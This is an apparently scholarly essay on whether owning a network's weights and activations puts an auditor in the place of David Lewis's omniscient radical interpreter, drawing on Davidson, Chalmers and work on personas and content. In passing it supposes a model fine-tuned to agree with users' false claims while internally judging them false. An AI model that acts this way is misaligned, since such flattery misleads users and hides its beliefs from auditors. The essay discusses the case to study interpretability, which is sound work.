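# Full access to a neural network's weights and Lewis's physically omniscient interpreter

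## Lewis's interpreter and why neural networks seem to fit it

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone believes, desires and means from facts stated without any mental or semantic terms. The American philosopher Donald Davidson named the task and set out a first version of it in a 1973 article. A year later another American philosopher, David Lewis, replied with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the subject. Lewis had human beings in mind, but his version now comes up in discussions of artificial neural networks. A company that has trained a network has a file with every number that training produced, and it can record each step of the network's computation on any input. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a human brain. This raises the question of whether the company is already in the position of Lewis's interpreter and, if it is, why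 it cannot simply read off what its network believes or aims at.

### Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked his readers to imagine that they know a man called Karl only as a physical system. They do not know what he believes, what he wants or what his sentences mean, but they have all the physical knowledge they could use. Lewis called this body of facts P and defined it very broadly. P covers the movements of Karl and each of his material parts, the forces they exert, and the light, sound and chemical substances they absorb or emit. It also covers the masses and charges of his particles and the fields that pervade him. It includes his past and present states, what causes what, and what would have happened had things gone otherwise. If necessary, P contains more abstract facts, for instance that Karl has some states, of unspecified character, that stand in a certain pattern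 of causes and effects. If Karl turned out to have an astral body, P would include the physics of astral bodies too.

P leaves out anything that presupposes a mind. It includes the fact that Karl's fingers move along certain paths and press with certain forces, but not the fact that he signs a check, because signing depends partly on what he intends.

The interpreter has to solve for three things from P. Ao is the full list of Karl's attitudes (his beliefs and desires), expressed in the interpreter's language. Ak is the list of the same attitudes as Karl would express them in his own language. M specifies what Karl's sentences mean. It chiefly gives their truth conditions (how things must be for each sentence to be true), and secondarily a grammar that builds those conditions from the parts of the sentence. Lewis gives an example in Pig Latin. Suppose Karl believes that snow is white. Ao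 includes that fact, and Ak includes the matching fact that Karl believes what he would express by "ownsnay isyay itewhay". An interpreter could establish the fact in Ak without knowing what the sentence is about. M connects the two by specifying that the sentence is true if and only if snow is white.

Attitudes come in degrees and change over time, so each entry in Ao or Ak relates Karl to a number, a moment and a proposition. For example, Karl might believe to degree 0.9, at noon, the proposition expressed by "It is raining" in a given context. The zero and unit of the scale for desires are arbitrary. A complete Ao would be a huge table, with a number for every proposition towards which Karl has an attitude at each moment of his life.

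P contains no mention of belief, so the interpreter needs a way to infer the rest from P. Lewis proposed six constraining principles, taken from the common-sense theory of persons. Among other things, they require the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl to give him good reasons for what he does.

### What fixes beliefs, and how anyone finds them out

Lewis used the story to ask how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind, or in his words, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He wrote that he was not really asking how anyone could find out the mental facts, and he did not offer the story as a research method.

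To "determine" something can mean to find it out, as a nurse determines a patient's temperature with a thermometer, or to make it what it is, as the motion of molecules determines that temperature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* uses temperature to explain the physicalism of W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher. Once the average kinetic energy of the molecules has a certain value, the temperature is fixed, even in a world without thermometers. Lewis was asking about Karl in the second sense. He wanted to know how far, and by what constraints, the physical facts make it the case that Karl believes one thing and not another.

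Lewis dramatized that question by imagining an interpreter, a "mighty knower", who knows all of P. If P and the principles together fix Karl's beliefs, then someone who knew all of P, knew the principles and never tired could in theory work out the beliefs. Lewis thought the device safe to use as long as one can also do without it.

Lewis's account assumes that two Karls who match exactly in P cannot differ in what they believe, desire or mean. He called this assumption a minimal materialism. P might still leave two interpretations equally good, but they would then be equally good for both Karls. The assumption also does not imply that anyone could restate facts about belief in the language of physics, though Lewis thought this possible if one takes that language broadly.

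Lewis acknowledged that a real interpreter knows only part of P and "may be limited in endurance, intelligence, or memory", but he set both obstacles aside as irrelevant to his topic. He also noted that a real interpreter has the advantage of not aspiring to know everything about Ao, Ak and M. Someone auditing an AI system likewise usually wants to answer only a few questions, such as whether the model knows that its answer is false.

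Lewis was little concerned with the practical side. Near the end of the paper, he considers that the problem may not break up into steps, so that the interpreter must fill in Ao, Ak and M all at once. He writes that this would be no great defeat, since a physically omniscient interpreter "will not mind trying all possible complete solutions" to see which ones fit. This is unobjectionable as an account of what makes an interpretation correct, but it is useless as a method for anyone with limited time.

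### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson's interpreter has far less evidence than Lewis's. Davidson took the outline from Quine, who imagined a translator of a wholly unknown language whose only evidence is what prompts speakers to assent to a sentence or dissent from it. Davidson's interpreter likewise watches speakers in their surroundings. He might notice that a speaker holds the sentence "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining nearby. After enough such observations, he tentatively concludes that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining.

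Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what she believes, so the interpreter cannot infer either without the other. Davidson's approach relies on a principle of charity. The interpreter first assumes that the speaker is broadly rational and mostly right about her surroundings, uses that assumption to assign meanings, and then revises the beliefs attributed to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes this as a process of mutual adjustment that continues until the theories of belief and meaning reach some sort of equilibrium.

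In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) says that Lewis's project starts from physical facts and Davidson's from behaviour alone. This is nearly right, but Davidson also let his interpreter know from the outset that a speaker holds a given sentence true, which is already a fact about her mind, though a minimal one. Lewis therefore treated Davidson's problem as a part of his own, one that starts with Karl's beliefs, as expressed in Karl's language, already known. Davidson's interpreter certainly has no access to the inside of the speaker's head.

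Davidson did not regard this as a handicap. The online essay *Davidson's Philosophy of Language of the Field Linguist* reports that he held that a fully informed interpreter of his kind could learn everything about what a speaker means and believes. This interpreter's evidence included what would cause a speaker to assent to each sentence, as well as what had already done so. The disagreement has practical consequences for machines. If Davidson is right, someone who can put any question to a network in any circumstances has, in principle, all the possible evidence about what it believes, and examining its internals can at most save labour. If inner structure helps to fix belief, two networks with identical behaviour might differ in what they believe, and only examining their internals would reveal the difference.

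### Weights, activations and white-box access

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. The basic component, a unit, takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and applies a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result a is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and constant 0.5, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs 1 and 1 give an activation of 1.5. The inputs 0 and 3 give −2.5, which f turns into 0. The weights are the same in both cases, but the activations differ. The constants usually count as weights too. Training adjusts the weights gradually, over many examples, to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while each new input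 produces a new set of activations.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers transform these lists in turn, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass. Chalmers estimates that the main stream of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, has somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token, though the exact figure is proprietary.

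*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as the unrestricted ability to observe a system's internal workings. Someone who has it can read the weights and record the activations of any forward pass. She can compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a particular weight or activation changed slightly. She can also overwrite activations during a run to see what comes out, or fine-tune the network by training its weights further on new examples. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of what evidence AI auditors need, white-box access covers the weights, the training procedure and the source code but typically not the training data, whereas Lewis's interpreter has Karl's entire history.

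Under black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and look at the outputs. As far as the public knew in early 2024, voluntary outside audits still relied mainly on this kind of evidence. The black-box auditor is much like Davidson's interpreter, but has a large advantage over anyone who studies people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and that the answers show how the system would behave in practice. A field linguist has to wait for rain to find out what speakers say when it rains.

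The advantage over neuroscience is even greater. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by the researcher Chris Olah, lists reasons why his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. The first is that he can get the response of every neuron to as many stimuli as he likes, while neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons.

### Chalmers's head start

Chalmers cites Olah's essay in support of a broader project, computational interpretation, which he adds to Davidson's behavioural interpretation and Lewis's physical interpretation. The aim is to work out a system's propositional attitudes (those, such as belief and desire, that have a proposition as their object) from the computational facts about the system and the relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs,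 and history. Chalmers does not list the voltages in the chips, so two machines of different make that run the same network in the same surroundings would receive the same interpretation.

Chalmers also suggests that a network's weights might encode its dispositional attitudes and its activations the occurrent ones. A dispositional attitude can be inactive, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent attitude is active, like a judgment someone is making at this moment. For readers who doubt that a network has beliefs, he offers a less demanding notion that requires no mind. In this thin sense, even a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

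The practical aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a system takes the algorithmic facts about a network as input and outputs a running list of the network's attitudes. In his toy example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgment, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. He notes that such a log could use the form Lewis gave to the entries in Ao and Ak. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers would therefore settle for logging the active attitudes or the most important ones.

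Lewis wrote that his problem was not "any real-life task". Chalmers replies that it is more of a real-life task for AI, since people can know nearly all the algorithmic facts about a system and can know what it would do under various conditions. He says this gives them "at least a head start".

Chalmers's claim is modest. He argues that if someone had a complete theory of the conditions under which a system has a given attitude, and complete knowledge of a network's algorithmic state and environment, she ought to be able to determine the network's attitudes. He grants that nobody has such a theory and that one may not be possible. He also grants that nobody can know all the algorithmic facts, because no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

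Chalmers does, however, change Lewis's reason for calling the task unreal. He says it is unreal largely because nobody has full knowledge of Karl's brain and behaviour. Lewis knew that nobody has it and thought it beside the point. His problem would have remained unreal even with a perfect scan of Karl, because he was asking what makes an interpretation correct, and a scan does not settle that. Having the data therefore makes Lewis's problem practical only for people who have already changed the question from what fixes a network's beliefs to how to find them out. That change is legitimate, but it brings back all the obstacles that Lewis could set aside, including some that have nothing to do with missing data.

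### Data and powers

The claim that white-box access "realizes" Lewis's interpreter can therefore mean that somebody now has the interpreter's data, a record of the subject as complete as P. Or it can mean that somebody has the interpreter's powers, and can draw every consequence of the data and try every possible interpretation against them. A file of weights gives its owner data, which is the head start Chalmers describes. It doesn't add to the owner's endurance, intelligence or memory, though the owner can run the network and have a computer do some of the work.

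Whether access to the weights puts anyone in the interpreter's position then comes down to four questions:

- Are the facts complete? P includes Karl's history, his dealings with his surroundings and everything he would have done in other circumstances. A weights file may lack some of this, or contain it only implicitly.
- Do the principles apply? Lewis claimed that almost any human being has a system of beliefs, desires and meanings that fits the common-sense theory of persons. He made no such claim for anything else, and a network might fit the theory badly or in several unrelated ways.
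- Can a bounded interpreter, one with limited time, memory and computing power, compute the consequences? That the weights settle what a network would do on every input does not make it feasible to work out what that is.
- Is the answer unique? Lewis left it open, in setting up the problem, whether there is one correct interpretation of Karl or many, and how far two correct ones could differ. If all the facts about a network together with all the principles still allow more than one interpretation, then more data and faster computers will not help to choose between them.

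## Which of Lewis's physical facts the weights supply

Lewis gives his interpreter several sorts of physical facts, which together make up P. Access to a network covers some sorts much better than others. Suppose an auditor has a language model's weights, the code that runs it, and a recording of every activation from the runs that interest her. The table compares what she has with the list in Lewis's paper.

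| Facts in P | What the weights, code and recorded activations provide |
|---|---|
| Present physical state | The whole computational state, but not the physics of the chips |
| Physical history | The recorded runs, but not the training or any unrecorded runs |
| Exchanges with the surroundings | The text that went in and came out, but not what caused it or what it led to |
| Causal and counterfactual dependences | Those inside the network, by implication and without a list; not how users, tools and other software would respond |
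| Higher-order facts about patterns of causes and effects | Those inside the network, again only by implication; not patterns that run through the surroundings |

A running network's present state consists mostly of activations, including many from earlier in the text. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, so they don't specify this state on their own. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the earlier activations persist. For every token, each layer of a language model computes key and value vectors, which are lists of numbers. The key indicates what kind of information is available at that token, and the value contains the information. The program stores both in the KV cache. When the model processes a later token, parts of the network called attention heads match it against the stored keys and fetch the corresponding values.

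To make its prediction at the 101st token of a text, Llama 3 70B, a model Meta released in 2024, draws on 8 heads in each of 80 layers at 100 earlier positions. That makes 64,000 links of 128 numbers each, or a little over eight million numbers, and an auditor can save all of them. Her recording omits the chips' voltages and temperatures, which P would include, but this loss is probably small because Lewis's constraining principles draw on Karl's behaviour, evidence and dispositions and don't mention the charges of particles.

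The weights and the code also imply, without listing them, the activations and probabilities that would have followed any other text. They imply higher-order facts too. For example, a network may have some state, of unspecified character, that arises whenever the text contains a mistake and that makes agreement less likely. If so, the weights imply that the network has such a state, but someone still has to find it.

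Both implications apply only to the network. If it had asked its user a question, the rest of the conversation would have depended on the user's answer, which the weights don't determine.

### Copies, repeated runs and interventions

An auditor can load a network's saved state into a thousand copies, change one word of the input for each, and compare the results. Nobody could return a real Karl to the state he was in at noon to see what he would do if the telephone rang.

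She can also change a single component and leave everything else as it was. Chalmers describes an experiment of this kind that Meng and colleagues ran in 2022 on the language model GPT-J. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the network produced "Paris". When they corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", it no longer did. They then repeated the corrupted run, restoring the original activations at one place at a time, to see where this brought "Paris" back. As one would expect, the last layer mattered most at the final word, but certain activations in a middle layer also had a strong effect. Each run establishes a causal fact of the kind P contains. The equivalent for Karl would be to disturb his brain while he answers a question, rewind him, and let him answer again with a few cells restored.

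A network's computation can't always be repeated exactly, because computers keep only so many digits of a number and the result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order may differ between chips, and on the same chip it may change when there are more conversations to process at once. Beckmann and Butlin consider the resulting differences plausibly too small to alter what a network's activations represent, but they can still alter its behaviour. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the two texts diverge from there. Programs also usually pick tokens partly at random, so an exact repeat needs the same random numbers too.

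### The software around the weights

A network's weights are one part of a larger program. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) notes in passing that a language model maintains no internal state between interactions. The surrounding program gives it a context window of limited length, which contains the system prompt (standing instructions about its role), the conversation so far and the latest message. The program then adds the network's answer to the window for the next round. The network therefore receives as text what Karl would remember from one minute to the next.

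Even someone with complete access to the weights therefore has to look elsewhere to find out how the system will behave. *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026) describes a system whose builders had full access to the weights, since they ran Qwen3.6-27B on their own hardware. They used a quantised version, in which the weights had been rounded to a coarser scale to save memory and were no longer exactly those that training had produced. The weights did not contain the system prompt or the settings for picking tokens, which were in a separate file, or the software that let the model call tools and send graphs and code to the user through a messaging service.

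The record of a conversation can be stored in different places. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 through their makers' public interfaces. With GPT-6 Astra, the record stayed on OpenAI's server, and each request linked to the one before. With Claude Fable 5.1, the researchers sent the whole conversation again at every turn. They gave neither model any tools or a system prompt, which kept the setting unusually simple. Many commercial assistants search the web, run code, and write notes to a memory file that the program loads into later conversations. Two assistants with identical weights but different memory files may give different answers to the question "Where do I live?" An auditor has to decide whether such a file belongs to the subject or to its surroundings, and she cannot determine this from the weights.

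### Training history

The largest omission is the network's past. For Karl, P includes a "life history of evidence and training", which the interpreter uses under Lewis's principle of Charity to work out what Karl ought to believe. Training produces the weights, but they are not a record of it, because different data in a different order could in principle produce the same weights.

A network's weights can be produced without training. In the tractor study, language models wrote the weights of a steering network directly. Someone who received only the finished file could not be certain whether the weights had been trained or written directly.

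This matters more on some theories of representation than on others. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey the main ones in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. On Fred Dretske's theory, an internal state represents what it carried information about at the end of the subject's learning period. Teleosemantic theories require representations to result from a selection process, such as evolution, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models qualifies. Two identical steering networks could therefore differ in what they represent if one was trained on thousands of hours of driving and the other was written straight into a file. On Dretske's theory, a state of the trained network might represent that the tractor is too far to the left, while the same state of the written network represents nothing, since it had no learning period. If a theory of this sort is correct, an auditor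 without the training history lacks some of the facts that determine what the network's states represent, not just evidence about what they represent.

A company can close much of this gap by keeping its training data and saving copies of the weights at intervals during training, which gives it a kind of record that nobody has of a human childhood.

### Which system plays Karl

Lewis could take his subject for granted, because Karl has one body with one skin around it. Someone who talks to a chatbot deals with several things at once, and philosophers disagree about which of them would have the beliefs, if anything does. Beckmann and Butlin discuss these candidates:

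- The model, an abstract function defined by the network's structure and weights.
- A physical instance, which is a particular piece of hardware that runs the model for some time.
- A virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread, which is a series of virtual instances that take over one conversation from each other, even if they run different models.
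- A persona, which is a stable character that the model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that people are talking to virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads". He rejects the model because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs and desires. He also rejects the hardware, because successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

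The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in the machine persists through a conversation as a mind would. He says only the transcript connects one step with the next, so the lasting companion is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the KV cache carries far more than the transcript does. They cite research in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". A pattern of activation for "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line and while the transcript contained no mention of a rabbit. The pattern then influenced the choice of words up to the rhyme.

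Moving a conversation to another server usually destroys the cache, because sending it is impractical. The new server rebuilds the cache by running the transcript through the network again. If the weights are the same, the activations come out nearly the same, including the plan to end on "rabbit". If the company switches models in the middle of the line, the new model builds its own cache with its own weights and might plan to end on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds in such a conversation, while Chalmers counts one thread. The disagreement affects what an auditor has to collect. She needs one set of weights and the transcript if Karl is a virtual instance, but the weights of every model that took a turn if Karl is a thread.

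Personas complicate the auditor's work further, because what an activation indicates can depend on the character the network is playing. Beckmann and Butlin report a finding by Gilg and colleagues (2026) about a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it favours a task. In the default assistant, activations were strong along this direction for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, they were strong for phishing. An auditor who assumed that the direction showed the model's preferences regardless of persona would reach different conclusions depending on which persona was active.

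White-box access may help her recognize which character is present, which a user has to guess from the text. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and recorded the average activations for each. Four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, although 19 were needed in Llama 3.3 70B.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character arises between the user and the network, as each forms expectations about the other, and that looking for it inside the network is a category mistake. They compare a chatbot conversation to two people playing Dungeons and Dragons as a queen and a bard. The queen and the bard have no minds of their own, since the players' minds explain the game more simply. Keeling and Street think conversations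 with chatbots have no equally good explanation that leaves out the character. Their argument depends on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has mental states if ascribing them allows efficient prediction of what it does, and they claim only that their conclusion is plausible. If they are right, P has to include facts about the user that no recording of the network's activations covers.

Which candidate the auditor should choose may depend on her question. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation are primarily about the language model, while questions about dispositions to act are primarily about the chatbot that developers build on it. This division seems sensible, and it means that complete access to one candidate may be poor access to another. An auditor can rely mostly on the weights to learn how a network encodes the location of the Eiffel Tower, but to learn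 what an assistant is trying to achieve, she also needs at least its instructions, its memory file and the conversation.

### Karl and others of his kind

Lewis (1983) added a postscript when the paper was reprinted in *Philosophical Papers* nine years later. He wrote that he had described the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", because Karl's beliefs can depend on facts about others of his kind. Karl might believe himself to be a fool even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not ascribe that belief to him. It is enough that Karl is in a certain physical state and that the best interpretation of that state in human beings generally is the belief that one is a fool.

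Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state S is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of its causes and effects. A 58C with a manufacturing defect can still get into S, but S no longer plays its normal role. Nothing about this machine on its own would justify interpreting S as having that number in register 17. Lewis says S is still that state, because that is what S is for any 58C.

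The interpreter therefore needs a scheme, a function s from an individual's total physical state at a moment to a set of attitudes and meanings. He judges each scheme by how well its results fit the constraining principles across all members of the kind at all times, including some members as they might have been. If s* is the best scheme and x is Karl's present state, then s*(x) gives Karl's attitudes, even if s* fits the principles badly in his case.

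A network's kind could include only exact copies of it, but considering the copies adds little, since every state has the same effects in each of them. All language models of the same design probably form too broad a kind. Beckmann and Butlin point out, in another context, that key and value vectors make sense only relative to the weights that computed them, and a different model cannot use them. The same activations would have quite different effects in two separately trained networks, so no single function from activations to attitudes could work for both.

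Lewis allows in a footnote that human hardware might differ so much between individuals that Karl's kind contains only Karl and some of his possible counterparts, in which case the correction would make little difference. Each separately trained network likewise seems to be the only actual member of its kind. If so, the postscript is less of a problem for weight access than it first appears, because the auditor can run that network in as many circumstances as she likes.

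The hard cases are close relatives, such as quantised copies and fine-tuned versions. Suppose that in an original model, state S arises when a user makes a false claim, and leads the network to object. A company then fine-tunes the model to be more agreeable. S still arises when a user makes a false claim, but the network now goes along with the claim. An auditor who considers the new model alone has little reason to interpret S as the judgment that the claim is false. If the model's kind includes the original, she could say that S is still that judgment and that the network has stopped acting on it. These findings differ greatly on whether the model knows that its answer is false, and she could not compare them properly with only the fine-tuned weights.

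Lewis gives no rule for such cases. He accepts that if it is unclear which kind is Karl's, and the candidates favour conflicting schemes, Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. The draft paper *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that the appeal to kinds has a much worse consequence. In a large population, one individual hardly affects how well a scheme fits overall, so a scheme could ascribe any coherent set of beliefs to that individual and probably still fit as well as any other. If this is right, appealing to Karl's kind loosens the connection between his own physical state and his beliefs far more than Lewis intended.

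### Two warehouses

The surroundings can affect content independently of what is typical. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that has, instead of H₂O, a different substance, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. A person on Earth who says "water" refers to H₂O, while her duplicate on Twin Earth refers to XYZ. Externalism is the view that such differences carry over to beliefs. Wide content depends partly on the surroundings, while narrow content depends only on the subject's internal state.

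A network can be in the same situation. Suppose two companies use identical copies of one network to answer questions about their stock. One copy reads the database of a warehouse in Leeds, and the other reads the database of a warehouse in Lyon. No instruction or record mentions either city. By coincidence, both databases have the same entries and the staff type the same questions, so the two copies have identical activations. Both find a record of 40 boxes in bay 7 and report that the bay holds 40 boxes. Then a thief empties bay 7 in Leeds, and nobody updates the database.

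The Leeds copy is now wrong about bay 7, and the Lyon copy is right. An externalist will take this as evidence that they have different beliefs, one about a bay in Leeds and the other about a bay in Lyon, because a single belief cannot be both true and false. An auditor with the weights, the activations and both transcripts would find no difference between the copies, and would have to follow the cables to learn which bay each belief concerns.

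The argument is not conclusive, because both copies could also be said to have the same belief, roughly that bay 7 of the warehouse whose records they are reading holds 40 boxes. Two people can both think "I am hungry" when only one of them is. Lewis analyses such first-person beliefs in his second postscript, where he says that "I am a fool", as an expression of Karl's belief, stands for the property of being a fool, which Karl ascribes to himself. Each copy could likewise ascribe to itself the property of being connected to a warehouse with 40 boxes in bay 7, though only the Lyon copy has that property.

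Putting the city's name in the instructions would give the auditor a useful clue, but some of the relevant facts would still be outside the network. Philosophers disagree about what makes a network's word "Leeds" refer to Leeds. Steffen Koch argues that the names in a model's output refer through chains of communication that lead back to the people who wrote the training data. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the model's words belong to those chains and appeals instead to the intention behind the model's design. On both accounts, the facts that determine what the name refers to are outside the weights.

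Chalmers has three replies to the externalist objection:

- Interpreters can add facts about the environment to their input. In the warehouse case, this means finding out which building each database describes. Chalmers concedes that it is not obvious in advance how to specify the relevant facts, and that some of them may be unknown.
- They can limit themselves to narrow content. He holds that all mental states have narrow as well as wide content, and that the narrow kind may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability.
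- They can mix the two approaches, using environmental facts where they have them and relatively narrow descriptions where they do not. Instead of saying that a system has beliefs about water, they can say that it has beliefs about "the clear liquid around here".

How much an auditor loses by considering only narrow content depends on what she wants to know. She can ignore the difference between Leeds and Lyon if she is checking whether the network is misreporting its records, but she has to send someone to look in the bay if she wants to know whether its beliefs are true.

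Lewis leaned towards narrow content. He wrote that the beliefs in Ao, the interpreter's list of Karl's attitudes, govern behaviour and are "in the head". His example is Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city under the name "Londres". The city is London, so it is true that Pierre believes London is pretty. If Pierre had been psychologically the same but in a different situation, the city he had heard of as "Londres" might have been Bristol. Lewis says the interpretation should ascribe the same beliefs to Pierre in both cases. By this standard, the two warehouse copies should also receive the same interpretation, whether or not the auditor knows about the cables. The missing facts about the environment therefore matter less for Lewis's project than for everyday statements about what a system believes.

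Lewis's point about kinds also applies to his narrow content, however, so that content is not purely internal. Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* (2004) quotes Lewis's 1994 claim that two intrinsic duplicates under the same laws of nature must be alike in narrow content "if they are of the same kind". Stalnaker objects that once duplicates of different kinds can differ in what they believe, it is no longer clear why anyone should want this sort of content. He would rather explain what duplicates share by what their surroundings share. The two warehouse copies, for instance, both deal with a bay 7 and a record of 40 boxes.

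Lewis's condition makes no difference to the warehouse copies, which came from the same file and presumably belong to the same kind. It could matter for the two steering networks, one trained and the other written directly into a file. Their weights are identical, but if their different origins put them in different kinds, even their narrow beliefs could differ, and examining the weights would not reveal the difference.

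## Deriving beliefs from the facts by Lewis's principles

Once an auditor has settled which system plays Karl and has collected as much of P as she can, she can turn to the constraining principles. Lewis took these from the common-sense theory of how people's beliefs, desires and words normally relate to what they perceive and do. He thought that this theory implicitly defines belief, desire and meaning, so a list of attitudes can count as Karl's only if it more or less fits the theory. He also wanted the theory to contain only common sense, because everyone shares the concept of belief and an interpreter who defined it by specialist findings would be changing the subject.

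### The six principles

Lewis proposed six principles, and warned that some might be redundant and that he might have missed others:

- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, with allowance for the life he has had.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour.
- Truthfulness: Karl's attitudes include those that make him a party to a convention of speaking truthfully in his language, as M interprets it.
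- Generativity: M assigns truth conditions by a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform ones.
- Manifestation: the sentences that Karl could be brought to utter normally express things he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy.
- Triangle: Karl's attitudes are the same whether he expresses them in his language or the interpreter expresses them in hers.

Lewis hoped to state Rationalization in the terms of decision theory. The interpreter lists the alternative ways in which Karl could behave at a given moment, so that exactly one of them comes true. She then works out the expected utility of each alternative a from the beliefs and desires she has ascribed to him:

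V(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, P(w | a) is Karl's degree of belief in w supposing he does a, and U(w) is how much he values w. (This P is a probability, not Lewis's body of physical facts.) The alternative Karl takes must have a value at least as high as any other.

Charity also has a more exact form. A crude version would give Karl the interpreter's own beliefs, but he may have had misleading evidence. Lewis therefore suggested that there must be a single inductive method m, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, such that

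m(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and m(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs.

Similarly, one system of basic values must yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. The match is only approximate because people's upbringing affects their inductive methods and basic values. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to avoid hasty generalization or to like raw eel.

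### Attitudes first

Lewis compared three ways of using the principles, the first of which borrows from Davidson. The interpreter guesses Karl's beliefs by Charity, uses Manifestation to find out which sentences he believes, and then adjusts beliefs and meanings together. She works out his desires from the rest of his behaviour, and repeats the process if the changes affect her earlier steps. People do something similar when they ask a chatbot what it thinks and treat its answer as a first guess at its beliefs. Lewis doubted this method because it makes no use of Truthfulness and doesn't use Karl's nonverbal behaviour to constrain his beliefs.

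Lewis favoured starting with attitudes and then turning to language. If the problem can't be divided this way, the interpreter must use a third method and fill in Ao, Ak and M together.

For a language model, the favoured method begins with Ao. The auditor looks for beliefs and desires that satisfy Charity and Rationalization, given the model's evidence and behaviour. At this stage she gives language no special attention. An interpreter of Karl would treat his remarks as sounds to be explained along with his walking and eating. Treating language as just more behaviour is harder with a language model, because nearly everything it does is output tokens.

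A model's behaviour is easier to describe without assuming that it has a mind when the model uses tools. When a coding assistant outputs a command that deletes a file, the auditor can describe the effect without assuming that the model meant anything by the command. Lewis described human behaviour in a similar way in *Reduction of Mind* (1994). A footballer's body moves in a way that would send a ball to a teammate if the ball were at his feet, the ground were level and the teammate were nearby. We can describe this movement without assuming anything about what the player believes, or even that he has a mind. Likewise, a model may output a string that would make a search engine return pages about Canberra if the surrounding program passed it on. Goldstein and Levinstein think that producing text gives even a model without tools a rich enough range of actions, since a person who could act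 only through text could still have beliefs and desires.

The auditor also has to decide what the model's alternatives are. She will learn more from situations where a few tokens settle something that matters, such as whether to answer a question or search for the answer, than from treating every token as a choice. A model rarely gains anything by starting a sentence with "The" rather than "A".

In the second step, she uses Ao to work out M. Lewis's example is the Pig Latin sentence "Ionlay!", which might be true if and only if a lion is present. On that interpretation, Karl should want not to utter it unless a lion is present, and should believe one is present when he hears it. He should also believe that the people he talks with have a similar desire and respond in the same way, and that they expect the same of him. For a coding assistant, the auditor might look for a desire to output "The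 test passed" only if the test passed, along with suitable expectations about the user. Generativity then extends the interpretation to sentences the assistant has never produced.

The third step uses the Triangle Principle to fill in Ak. If the assistant believes to degree 0.9 that the test passed, and "The test passed" is true just in case the test passed, then it believes to degree 0.9 what it would express by that sentence. Manifestation needs no separate check, because a rational speaker who wants to utter only truths will normally utter sentences he believes.

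Stalnaker doubts that Lewis can keep to this order. He points out that Lewis's most detailed later account of content begins with a language and interprets all its words together so that the speaker's whole theory comes out as nearly true as possible. Stalnaker can't see how to turn this into an account of thought without assuming that people think in something like sentences, which Lewis wanted to avoid assuming. The doubt is especially relevant to a model without tools, because the auditor may struggle to assign it any attitudes until she treats its tokens as words.

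### What counts as a model's evidence

Charity requires the auditor to know the model's evidence, which could be the text in its prompt, the text it was trained on, or both. Lewis distinguished a person's evidence, which leads to beliefs through an inductive method, from the person's training, which can change the method. A language model's training seems both to supply evidence and to change the method.

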